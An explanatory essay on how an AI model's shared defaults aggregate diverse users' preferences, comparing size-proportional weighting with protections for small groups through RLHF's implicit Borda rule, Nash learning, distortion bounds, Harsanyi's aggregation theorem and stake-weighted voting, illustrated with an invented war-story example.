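# Weighting groups by size or protecting small groups when setting an AI model's shared defaults

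## What is being decided when everyone shares one default?

People all over the world use general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and most of their requests leave a lot unsaid. If someone asks for a war story without saying how graphic it should be, the model still has to choose. Its *default* is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given instructions. The company that trains the model sets the default, deliberately or by accident, and everyone gets the same one, including people who disagree about what it should be.

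An *aggregation rule* is a procedure, such as majority voting, that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. Two broad families of rules are proposed for setting defaults. One gives each group of users influence in proportion to its size. The other protects small groups, for instance by judging each option by how the worst-off group fares under it, or by giving small groups extra weight or a veto. A *group* here means people with similar preferences over model behaviour, whether or not they share a nationality, religion or other demographic label. The two families can pick different defaults from the same preferences, and part of the dispute over which to use is about what sort of thing the rule is supposed to pick.

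### Three contested defaults

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave and states many of their defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents defaults as overridable starting points, the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Neither users nor developers (the businesses that build products on the model) can change hard rules, however. The cases below come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, so they illustrate what a default is but may not match what ChatGPT does now.

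In the October version, OpenAI (2025) gave an example answer to the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The answer presents the arguments for an increase (revenue for public services and fairness) and against it (the risk of lower investment and capital flight) without reaching a verdict. A question about legalising euthanasia gets the same treatment, but the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI therefore had to draw a line between contested and settled questions, and a user who regards euthanasia as killing may well think it drew the line in the wrong place. OpenAI also classed a refusal to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in its own right, because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo.

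Graphic fiction raises a different kind of disagreement. The October version barred erotica and extreme gore except in scientific, historical, artistic and similar contexts, and OpenAI did not let users override this rule. But the exception for artistic contexts still allows a wide range of detail, so a default determines how closely a war story describes a wound when the user has not said.

Suppose a user asks whether he may miss Friday prayers for a job interview. The model could answer from inside the religion, as an adviser at the mosque would, report what different scholars hold, or treat the matter as a personal choice and talk about rescheduling. Believers of different kinds and people with no religion will disagree about which answer is respectful. Under the October version, the model was supposed to give proper cultural context when presenting less mainstream religious traditions.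 Its example was the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. An acceptable answer explained why communities value jirgas and mentioned the criticism on human rights grounds. Adding that modern courts should probably replace them made the answer unacceptable, though a secular reformer might consider that answer the honest one.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on its survey of over 1,000 people, OpenAI accepted that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. It has also listed its principle of objectivity and its rule on erotica and gore among those whose values people could plausibly consider subjective.

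### Why a default matters when users can change it

How much a default matters when anyone can switch it off depends on how the switching works. In the April version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguished guidelines, which context alone can override, from user-level defaults, which give way only to an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. The objective stance on moral questions was a user-level default, so a user who wanted something else had to notice the stance, know that it was adjustable, and ask. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but kept this distinction. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that explicit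 instructions still override user-level principles and that guidelines remain weak.

Noticing a default is harder than changing it. A programmer who wanted bare code but gets a long explanation sees the problem at once and fixes it with a few words. But a reader who doesn't know that the model left out an argument about taxes can't ask for it, and someone who finds graphic violence distressing has already read the passage by the time she knows to object. OpenAI called a model's defaults "powerful", which seems right, though it gave no figures on how often people change them. If nearly everyone changed them, the choice of default would matter much less than people debating this subject assume.

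In April 2025 OpenAI explained why a company should fix defaults in advance. It said a model could in theory work out some of these answers from higher principles, but that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes behaviour less predictable. Greater intelligence would help with part of this, but OpenAI argued in 2026 that it would not settle the contested cases. Unlike a mathematics problem, a trade-off between values has no answer that a model can find through intelligence alone. People have to choose which trade-off the model makes, and they disagree about which to choose.

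### How preferences reach the model

People's preferences get into the model by two main routes. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form. An *annotator*, a person who compares or rates model responses to produce training data, typically sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The company uses many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts how good any response to a prompt is and expresses this as a single number, the reward. RLHF then trains the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

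The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response *y* to response *y′* to be

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

and *r* is the reward. Equal scores correspond to an even split among annotators, and a lead of one point corresponds to about 73% preferring the higher-scoring response. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

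Suppose that 100 annotators compare a gory passage with a restrained one and 60 prefer the gory one. The reward model gives each passage a single score. The other 40 annotators affect the gap between the two scores, but the scores don't show who they were or what they had in common. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is fair when evaluators largely agree, but poor when they want different things. In that case, fitting the scores applies an aggregation rule, whether or not anybody at the company meant to choose one. The annotators are also only a small sample standing in for a far larger population of users.

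The other route is to use written principles. *Constitutional AI* is a method that trains a model to follow a list of principles in ordinary language, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) drew such a list from members of the public through an online deliberation platform. Written principles are easier to inspect than a reward model's scores, but they do not remove the aggregation problem. Halpern and colleagues observe that people must first combine their views on which principles to adopt, and that somebody must still use discretion when two principles conflict.

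In practice, these routes are combined. OpenAI uses different techniques to train different aspects of behaviour towards the Model Spec, and acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the text. An aggregation rule can therefore set a target that training will meet only approximately.

### One answer, a mix of answers, or a policy

Arguments about fair defaults often slide between three different objects, and the word "proportional" changes its meaning from one to the next.

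In the simplest case, the rule picks one response to one prompt, and every user who sends that prompt gets it. A response usually can't be split among groups in proportion to their size (a refusal, for example, can't be), so "proportional" can describe only each group's influence on the decision. *Size-proportional weighting* means adding up groups' votes or utilities, with each group weighted by its number of members. (A *utility* is a number for how well an outcome serves a person or group.) A group with a tenth of the users has a tenth of the weight, but may still get an answer it hates.

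An answer that surveys opinions is a partial exception, because its author can divide the space among them. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wanted the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This leaves open whose acceptance counts (the user's country, the world or experts), and the evidence may not favor the most widely accepted position. Dividing the space also wouldn't work for the war story, because a gory paragraph followed by a tactful one would satisfy nobody.

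A rule may instead choose a mix of answers to the same prompt. Language models already draw each response from a probability distribution over possible responses. With a mix, "proportional" can describe results. A group has a *proportional share* when it gets its way in at least the fraction of outcomes that matches its fraction of the population. An answer that suits a tenth of the users would then appear at least one time in ten, though not necessarily to those users. Training also tends to work against mixing. Halpern and colleagues note that when developers optimise hard against the reward model, even a small gap in scores can shift a large amount of probability towards the higher-scoring response.

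The last object is a policy, a plan that covers thousands of prompts at once. Each prompt may have one fixed answer, and a proportional share then means that a group with a tenth of the users gets its way on at least 100 of every 1,000 prompts. Unlike the other two objects, a policy requires a judgement about how much each prompt matters to each group. A group that gets its way on 100 prompts about code formatting but loses on every question about its religion has its proportional share, but little reason to be satisfied. Policies are also what companies produce in practice. Annotators see only a sparse sample of prompts, from which the reward model must generalise to the rest, and one sentence of a written principle can settle the answers on taxes, euthanasia and many other topics.

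Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, uses different methods depending on what is being decided. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) match the stages of AI development with different voting problems. These include multi-winner voting, in which voters elect a set of options, and portioning, in which they divide a fixed total. Choosing a mix of answers looks most like portioning, with probability as the total. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues also remark that the weights of different groups may need to change from one decision to the next. A rule that is right for one kind of decision may therefore not be right for another.

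### A running example

The rules are easier to compare with an invented example, in which a user asks for a short story about a soldier in a besieged city without saying how violent it should be. Group A makes up 60% of users and likes war fiction to be as realistic as possible. Group B, with 30%, wants the danger to feel real but does not want to dwell on injuries. Group C, with 10%, does not want to read about violence at all. Some of its members have lived through a war and others object on religious grounds, but they form one group because they want the same thing from the model.

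The company can choose among four defaults. The last three columns give each group's utility, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Default | What the model writes | A (60%) | B (30%) | C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Fighting, wounds and deaths in full detail | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| q | Fighting on the page, with the injuries kept brief | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| r | Fighting out of sight, with only its aftermath described | 5 | 6 | 5 |
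| s | No violence; the story follows daily life between attacks | 0 | 3 | 10 |

From best to worst, the rankings are:

- A: p, q, r, s
- B: q, r, p, s
- C: s, r, q, p

A's favourite is C's worst.

The table simplifies in ways that matter later. It treats everyone in a group as alike, and it covers only what users get if they keep the default, so it doesn't describe a member of C who types "nothing violent, please." Its strongest assumption is that a point of utility is worth the same in every group, and annotators' comparisons can't confirm this. A loses three points when it gets its second choice instead of its first, B loses one and C loses five, yet an annotator from any group who compared those two options would leave the same record, a single mark beside the preferred response.

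## What does standard training already do with majorities and minorities?

Standard training implicitly aggregates preferences with an old voting rule. This rule doesn't add up groups' utilities by size, and any protection it gives small groups is accidental.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose that the company has unlimited comparisons and can give each response to a prompt its own score, independent of the others. Halpern and colleagues set out what the Bradley–Terry fit does in this ideal case. Let *D* be the distribution from which the compared responses come, and let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. Training minimises

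−E[*P*(*y* ≻ *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))]

with *y* and *z* both drawn from *D*. Nudging a single score *r*(*y*) changes this loss at a rate proportional to the average, over rivals *z*, of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y* ≻ *z*). At the minimum that average must be zero for every response, so

E_z[σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))] = E_z[*P*(*y* ≻ *z*)].

The right-hand side is the *Borda score* of *y*, the rate at which annotators prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward, and the winner under the *Borda rule* gets the highest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same ordering results from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on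 comparisons without a separate reward model.

The equation fixes each response's overall win rate but not its win rate against any particular rival. Suppose ten users want the war story, six from group A, three from B and one from C, and each default gets a point every time one of them prefers it to another default. The brief-injuries version *q* gets 22 points, the fully detailed *p* gets 21, *r* gets 14 and *s* gets 3. So *q* has the highest reward, although six of the ten prefer *p* to *q*. If the four defaults come up equally often, solving the equation gives *q* a reward about 0.13 higher than *p*'s, which predicts that 47% of annotators prefer *p* to *q*, when 60% actually do. More data wouldn't correct this, because the fit matches every default's total even when that means getting this pair wrong.

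A faithful size-weighted rule would have chosen *p*, whose average utility is 7.2 against 6.6 for *q*. A rule that put group C first would also have rejected *q*, because *q* gives C 3 points and *r* gives it 5. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broad acceptability over deep support, and mention the standard complaint that this rewards bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of users who want summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium-length ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward of the three lengths but still win under Borda.

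The winner also depends on which responses were in the comparisons. Of our ten users, nine prefer *q* to *r* but only six prefer *p* to *r*, so comparisons with *r* help *q* more than *p*. If *r* came up less than a third as often as *p* and *q* together, *p* would take the lead. The model that generates the candidate responses determines how often *r* comes up, and users don't control this. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model also changes the scores of all the other answers when it writes one answer in many slightly different wordings. Shirali and colleagues studied 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each answer option entered the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of them and the top answer on 136. Since the result can change while every user's preferences stay the same, it's hard to call the rule size-weighted.

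### Majority labels and Nash learning

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments have annotators vote on each comparison and keep only the winner. A 60–40 split and a 90–10 split then produce the same label. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such labels gives the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the war story, *p* wins three contests, *q* two, *r* one and *s* none. The default, *p*, is also the *Condorcet winner*, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, and it has at least 60% support in every contest. Under this rule, a group with more than half the annotators gets its favourite on every prompt, however much everyone else dislikes it.

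Borda gives a majority no such guarantee. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins under Borda by 7 points to 6, although most of the group likes blue best.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and chooses Condorcet winners when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, so a guarantee about the recorded labels is only a weak guarantee about the population, which may be split 60–40 on the same pair.

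*Nash learning from human feedback* does without the score altogether. It trains a model to produce responses that annotators prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, Halpern and colleagues show that the target is a *maximal lottery*, a mix of responses *π* that satisfies

E[*P*(*y* ≻ *z*)] ≥ ½, with *y* drawn from *π* and *z* from any other mix.

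Where there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery puts all its probability on it. A model trained with Nash learning would therefore write the fully detailed war story every time, and group C would get 0 out of 10. The lottery mixes responses only when majority preferences form a cycle, for instance when most people prefer *x* to *y*, most prefer *y* to *z* and most prefer *z* to *x*. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That does not make mixing almost certain, because, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out, a Condorcet winner can exist alongside a cycle among responses that all lose to it.

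### How a small lead becomes a near-certain answer

How far a lead in reward carries over into the model's answers depends on the weight, usually written *β*, that RLHF puts on its penalty for drifting from the starting model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the result for two responses. If a share *m* of annotators prefers *y*, the ideal trained model produces *y* with probability

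*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) · *m*^(1/*β*)

where *π*₀ is the starting model. Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to the 100th or the 10th power. With *β* at 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer, an 80–20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

The four war stories follow the same arithmetic. If the starting model is equally likely to write any of them, *q*'s lead of 0.13 points over *p* gives *q* about 79% of the answers at *β* = 0.1 and *p* about 21%. At *β* = 0.01, the model writes *p* about twice in a million answers. The versions that C prefers, *r* and *s*, almost never appear even at *β* = 0.1.

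Sharpening is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If the minority labels are mostly mistakes, raising the shares to a high power filters them out, much as a majority vote would. But it also filters out minority labels from people who have lived through a war and mean what they say.

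Sharpening also explains a result that at first seems to support pooled training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure a user's welfare as the utility she gains compared with a coin flip between the two candidate responses. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same fixed features of a response, and that users send the same mix of prompts that annotators saw. They prove that a model trained on pooled labels has the same effect on each person's expected welfare as a lottery that answers each prompt by drawing an annotator at random and following that person's choice. A group with a tenth of the annotators would settle a tenth of the prompts, which seems proportional.

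But in their analysis the model picks between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. A *β* of 0.1 multiplies every gap between scores by ten before the model picks, so the equivalence no longer holds. Even without this scaling, the lottery approximates size-weighting poorly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its average welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. This happens when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

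They also fitted individual preferences for 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices between language model responses. Some of these people did worse under pooled RLHF than they would have with a coin flip. Some also did worse than a coin flip under the welfare-maximising model, so the harm comes partly from giving everyone the same model, not only from pooling.

### What happens to a small group's labels

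The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so raising the score of one response shifts others. Halpern and colleagues review what can go wrong when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and comparisons that are numerous, or whose responses differ along influential features, dominate the fit. In some cases, every annotator prefers one response to another and the fitted reward still ranks them the wrong way round. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), where this result first appeared, shows that fitting to majority votes instead doesn't prevent this. These examples are constructed and shouldn't be expected to be common. But they show that fitting can override even a unanimous preference, so it can also override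 a preference held by one user in ten.

The size of a group matters directly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove for this kind of reward that the distance between the pooled parameters and the ones that would suit a given group is at least

*ε*(1 − *η*) / 4*D*

where *η* is the group's share of the data, *ε* measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups, and *D* is a cap on the size of the features. The smaller and more unusual the group, the larger the minimum error.

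The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of the data came from a group that wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, and 20% from a group that wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have pleased everyone. The trained model wrote positive reviews but ignored length, which failed the minority without benefiting the majority. Borda scoring alone doesn't explain this. Between two equally positive reviews, the majority should split evenly and the minority should choose the shorter one, so the shorter review should win about 60% of comparisons. The minority's preference was lost somewhere between the labels and the finished model.

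For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on the pooled labels and varied the ratio of users from the two groups. The table gives the share of test comparisons on which the reward model agreed with each group. The last column is the average of the two groups' figures, weighted by each group's share of the training users.

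| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

Most of the damage to the minority comes at the first step, when the majority is only twice its size and the minority already does slightly worse than it would with a coin flip. From the first row to the last, the minority loses 28 percentage points and the majority gains about 5. The size-weighted figure ends up where it started, so a developer who watched only that figure would see nothing wrong at 10:1. The annotators were simulated and each group had only ten test users, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers. Chakraborty and colleagues went on to train a model for whichever group was doing worst.

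A group can also be served worse without being outnumbered. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model fitted to their 971 comparisons agreed with one group 56.2% of the time and with the other two 41.2% and 40.3%. The study calls the best-served group the majority, but the groups were the same size, so size can't explain the gap. When they sorted the raters into clusters and fitted a separate reward model to each, agreement rose for every group, to between 63.5% and 73.1%. This is a very small simulation with a very simple reward model, and a pooled model that is right less than half the time overall may just be a bad model. Still, the result suggests that a pooled model can fit one group better for reasons unrelated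 to its size.

### What anonymous comparisons leave out

A better reward model would fix some of these failures, but it could not turn pooled labels into a faithful size-weighted average. Suppose that annotators compare two responses, *a* and *b*. About a fifth of them prefer *a* by 5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and pick it 99% of the time. The rest prefer *b* by half a point and pick it 62% of the time. The pooled labels split 50–50, although the size-weighted average favours *a* by about 0.6 points. The labels would split the same way if everybody were indifferent, or if the roles of *a* and *b* were reversed, in which case the average would favour *b*. Collecting more anonymous labels would not help to tell these populations apart.

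Shirali and colleagues prove this in general. With at least two responses, two types of user, and any smooth link between strength of preference and choice, no method can learn the ranking by users' average reward without information about who gave which label. This is because choices compress differences in intensity. In the example, the smaller group cares ten times as much as the larger one, but its choices lean only four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 12). Small groups with strong preferences, such as group C, lose most from this compression.

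Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much can go missing. They define the *distortion* of a training method as a worst-case ratio: the highest average utility that any model could have achieved, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number *k* says how closely people's choices track them. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

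(*k*/2) · (1 + e^(−*k*)) / (1 − e^(−*k*))

if there are many possible responses. At *k* = 5, the value in the example above, this is about 2.5, so the best response may be worth two and a half times as much to the average user as the one that training selects. The proof uses the same kind of population, a small group that loves one response and a large group that mildly prefers all the others, with the sizes chosen so that every comparison comes out even.

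Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. Borda's distortion can be worse, but never more than the square of the bound, which is about 6.4 at *k* = 5. Those figures don't include the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in *k*, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds. This growth occurs when the starting model hardly ever produces the response that dominated the comparisons. Training must then choose between responses that annotators rarely compared with each other and whose fitted relative scores are wrong.

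Nash learning therefore has the best worst-case guarantee for average utility, but it is also the method that gives group C nothing in the war story. A method can do well on average utility without protecting small groups.

Pooled training appears to do better in typical cases than in the worst cases. Shirali and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled labels from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons. Agreement rose to 93.9% when labels from every type were available for each comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied human choices in four areas, including kidney allocation and language model responses. They did not find the pattern that produces the unbounded losses, in which a few people have strong preferences and many others mildly oppose them. But none of these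 datasets covered graphic violence or religious practice, where that pattern seems more likely.

Collecting the missing information takes little extra labeling. In the example with *a* and *b*, someone from the intense fifth would almost always choose *a*, whereas an indifferent person would waver, so two labels from the same person are enough to start to tell the populations apart. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much the strength of preference varies among users, and then correct DPO accordingly. This correction is approximate. Their exact method needs a label from every type of user on every comparison, and it can use only the comparisons on which all the labels agree.

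Rules that protect small groups need the same information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two responses a more egalitarian rule should prefer, because an indifferent population and a sharply divided one can produce the same data. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotator types, and a developer could then optimise for any rule it chose. A company that discards the link between labels and annotators cannot apply either family of rules faithfully.

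## Why should a group's weight follow its size?

Suppose the company does keep the link between labels and annotators, and knows how much utility each group gets from each default. Size-proportional weighting counts every user once, so it picks the default with the highest average utility across all users. For the fully detailed war story *p*, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The other defaults score 6.6 (*q*), 5.3 (*r*) and 1.9 (*s*). So the company would choose *p*, and group C would get 0 out of 10.

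Anyone who defends size-weighting has to explain why that result is acceptable. The defences from welfare economics and political theory support slightly different rules, because the first is about adding up utilities and the second is about counting votes.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians had long held that the good of a society is the sum of its members' well-being, but they gave little reason for adding well-being up instead of combining it in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a reason. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued from how people should evaluate *prospects*, which are lotteries over outcomes, such as an even chance of *p* or *r*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate his premises roughly as follows:

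1. For each person, the ranking of prospects from better to worse obeys expected utility theory. One prospect is better for her than another exactly when its expected utility is higher.
2. The overall ranking, which covers what is better all things considered, obeys the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

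It follows that the overall ranking orders outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities,

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), with every weight *a* greater than zero.

The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob. Give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0, and let *W*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann an outcome worth *u* and Bob one worth *v*, while tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann *u* and Bob his worst, while tails gives Bob *v* and Ann her worst. Ann faces the same chances in both flips, and so does Bob, so by the third premise the flips are equally good. By the second premise, the value of a flip is the average value of its two results. Therefore

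½*W*(*u*, *v*) + ½*W*(0, 0) = ½*W*(*u*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *v*),

which gives *W*(*u*, *v*) = *W*(*u*, 0) + *W*(0, *v*). Where only Ann's outcome varies, the overall ranking has to follow hers, and this makes *W*(*u*, 0) a fixed multiple of *u*. The same holds for Bob, so *W* is a weighted sum.

Egalitarians can object to the step that treats the two flips as equally good, because the second always leaves one person with the worst outcome and the other better off, and the first never does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, acknowledges that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the third premise when applied to lotteries. The proof also assumes that outcomes can be recombined freely, so that Ann can do well while Bob does badly, and the other way round. This isn't possible for users who share a default.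 Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory may consider outcomes that are merely possible, and note that a version of the theorem holds without the assumption, although the weights may then not be unique.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires the weights to be positive but doesn't require them to be equal. If each member of C counted as much as four other users, the weighted total would be 7.5 for *q* and 7.2 for *p*, so *q* would win. If each counted as much as eight, the model would leave out violence altogether. All these rules satisfy Harsanyi's premises, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

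Equal weights need a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality: two outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good. Each person then counts the same, and a group's weight is its headcount. Harsanyi had another argument that leads there more directly. Imagine an observer who must pick a default before finding out which user he will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. He has a 60% chance of belonging to A, a 30% chance of belonging to B and a 10% chance of belonging to C, so his expected utility from *p* is 7.2. If he maximises expected utility, he will choose as size-weighting does. (The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a similar position would protect the worst-off instead, and Harsanyi attacked that view.)

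Impartiality makes sense only if one person's utility can be compared with another's, and expected utility theory provides no common unit. If the company multiplied all of C's figures by four, they would still represent the same preferences, including those between lotteries, but *q* would beat *p*. So choosing C's unit amounts to choosing its weight. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thought that people can compare the gains others get from ordinary goods reasonably well, but warned of errors when those people come from a very different culture. He conceded that the difficulty might be insurmountable for some cultural activities, such as an obscure form of abstract art. He was reassured that few public decisions depend on such comparisons, but defaults for graphic fiction and religious advice probably do.

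A third gap comes from the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the utilities in the theorem needn't be amounts of well-being. If the war-story figures measure well-being and each person's utility is the square root of her figure, the average utilities are 2.55 for *q* and 2.50 for *p*, so *q* ranks higher even though everyone still counts once. Ranking options this way is a form of *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem ties this priority to attitudes to risk, so that if it is better for a person to keep a moderate level of well-being than to gamble it on double or nothing, gains to the badly off should count for more. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, which would make much of the dispute about words. A company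 still has to decide which scale its survey figures are on, and in the war story that decision alone can change the default.

### The argument from equal votes

Counting votes avoids these measurements because the company needs to know only which of two defaults each user prefers. In this case, *p* beats *q* by 60 votes to 40. The usual justification for counting votes is that people who share a decision are equals, and giving each of them an equal say recognises this.

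Mráz (2023), in *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?*, divides the argument for equal power into the claim that power should be distributed so as to realise or express people's equal status and the claim that equal status always requires equal power. He rejects the second as a general claim, partly because an equal vote is worth less to a permanent minority. But he thinks an equal share of power is valuable in its own right, as a fair share, and that a permanent minority should get equal status with as little departure from equal power as possible. Applied to defaults, this means that a company that wants to give some users extra weight must justify it. That seems right, since users haven't elected the company and can't vote it out if it favours the wrong people.

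### When some people have more at stake

When every vote counts equally, a mild preference has as much weight as an urgent one. Suppose a company is deciding whether its model should put a one-line warning before violent passages. Of 100 users, 90 find the warning slightly annoying and would lose half a point each. The other 10 have lived through a war and would gain 6 points each. The warning loses by 90 votes to 10, although the minority would gain 60 points in total and the majority would lose only 45.

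The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey think that cases like this show what is wrong with equal power as an ideal. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, they propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference that the available options make to her interests, and feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to create one. They think equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. The principle also supports local government, which leaves local decisions to the people they affect, and basic rights, which protect choices in which one person has nearly all the stake, such as what to believe. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that equal power can itself be disrespectful when it subjects people with a lot to lose to the will of people who are barely affected.

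They also prove a theorem about voting. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well option *x* serves person *i*'s interests, and let *f* be an increasing function that flattens out as interests rise, so that gains to the badly off count for more. In a vote between *x* and *y*, give person *i* the weight

|*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|.

If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, this weighted majority ranks the options by the sum of *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) over all *i*, which is a prioritarian ranking. The weight cast for *x* minus the weight cast for *y* equals the sum for *x* minus the sum for *y*, so *x* wins exactly when its sum is higher. Because each option has a single total, majorities can't form a cycle, as they can when all votes have equal weight.

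The theorem also covers the limiting case in which *f* is a straight line and gives no priority to anyone. The weighted vote then reproduces the size-weighted sum of utilities. So the objection about stakes applies to counting heads and not to adding up utilities, which takes stakes into account already. In the vote between *p* and *q*, the totals for 100 users are:

| Weight given to each person | A, for *p* | B and C, for *q* | Winner |
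|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 60 | 30 + 10 = 40 | *p* |
| Points at stake | 180 | 90 + 30 = 120 | *p* |
| Difference between square roots of points | 31.0 | 19.4 + 17.3 = 36.7 | *q* |

Every user has 3 points at stake in this pair, so weighting votes by points gives the same result as equal votes. Taking square roots helps C's members most because they start from zero. The vote for *q* therefore depends on giving priority to the badly off, and unequal stakes alone wouldn't produce it.

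A person's weight has to change from one pair of options to the next. Group A has 10 points at stake between *p* and *s* but only 2 between *q* and *r*, so a single weight for the topic of violence would misstate A's stake in at least one of these decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that setting weights pair by pair may be tedious, and offer the principle as a guideline when the full procedure isn't feasible. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby go further and argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her.

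### Who would measure the stakes?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which side she is on, so a company that could measure stakes exactly might still need a vote. This is plausible for the war story. The company might know that depictions of war matter a great deal to people who have lived through one, but not whether they want restraint or an honest account.

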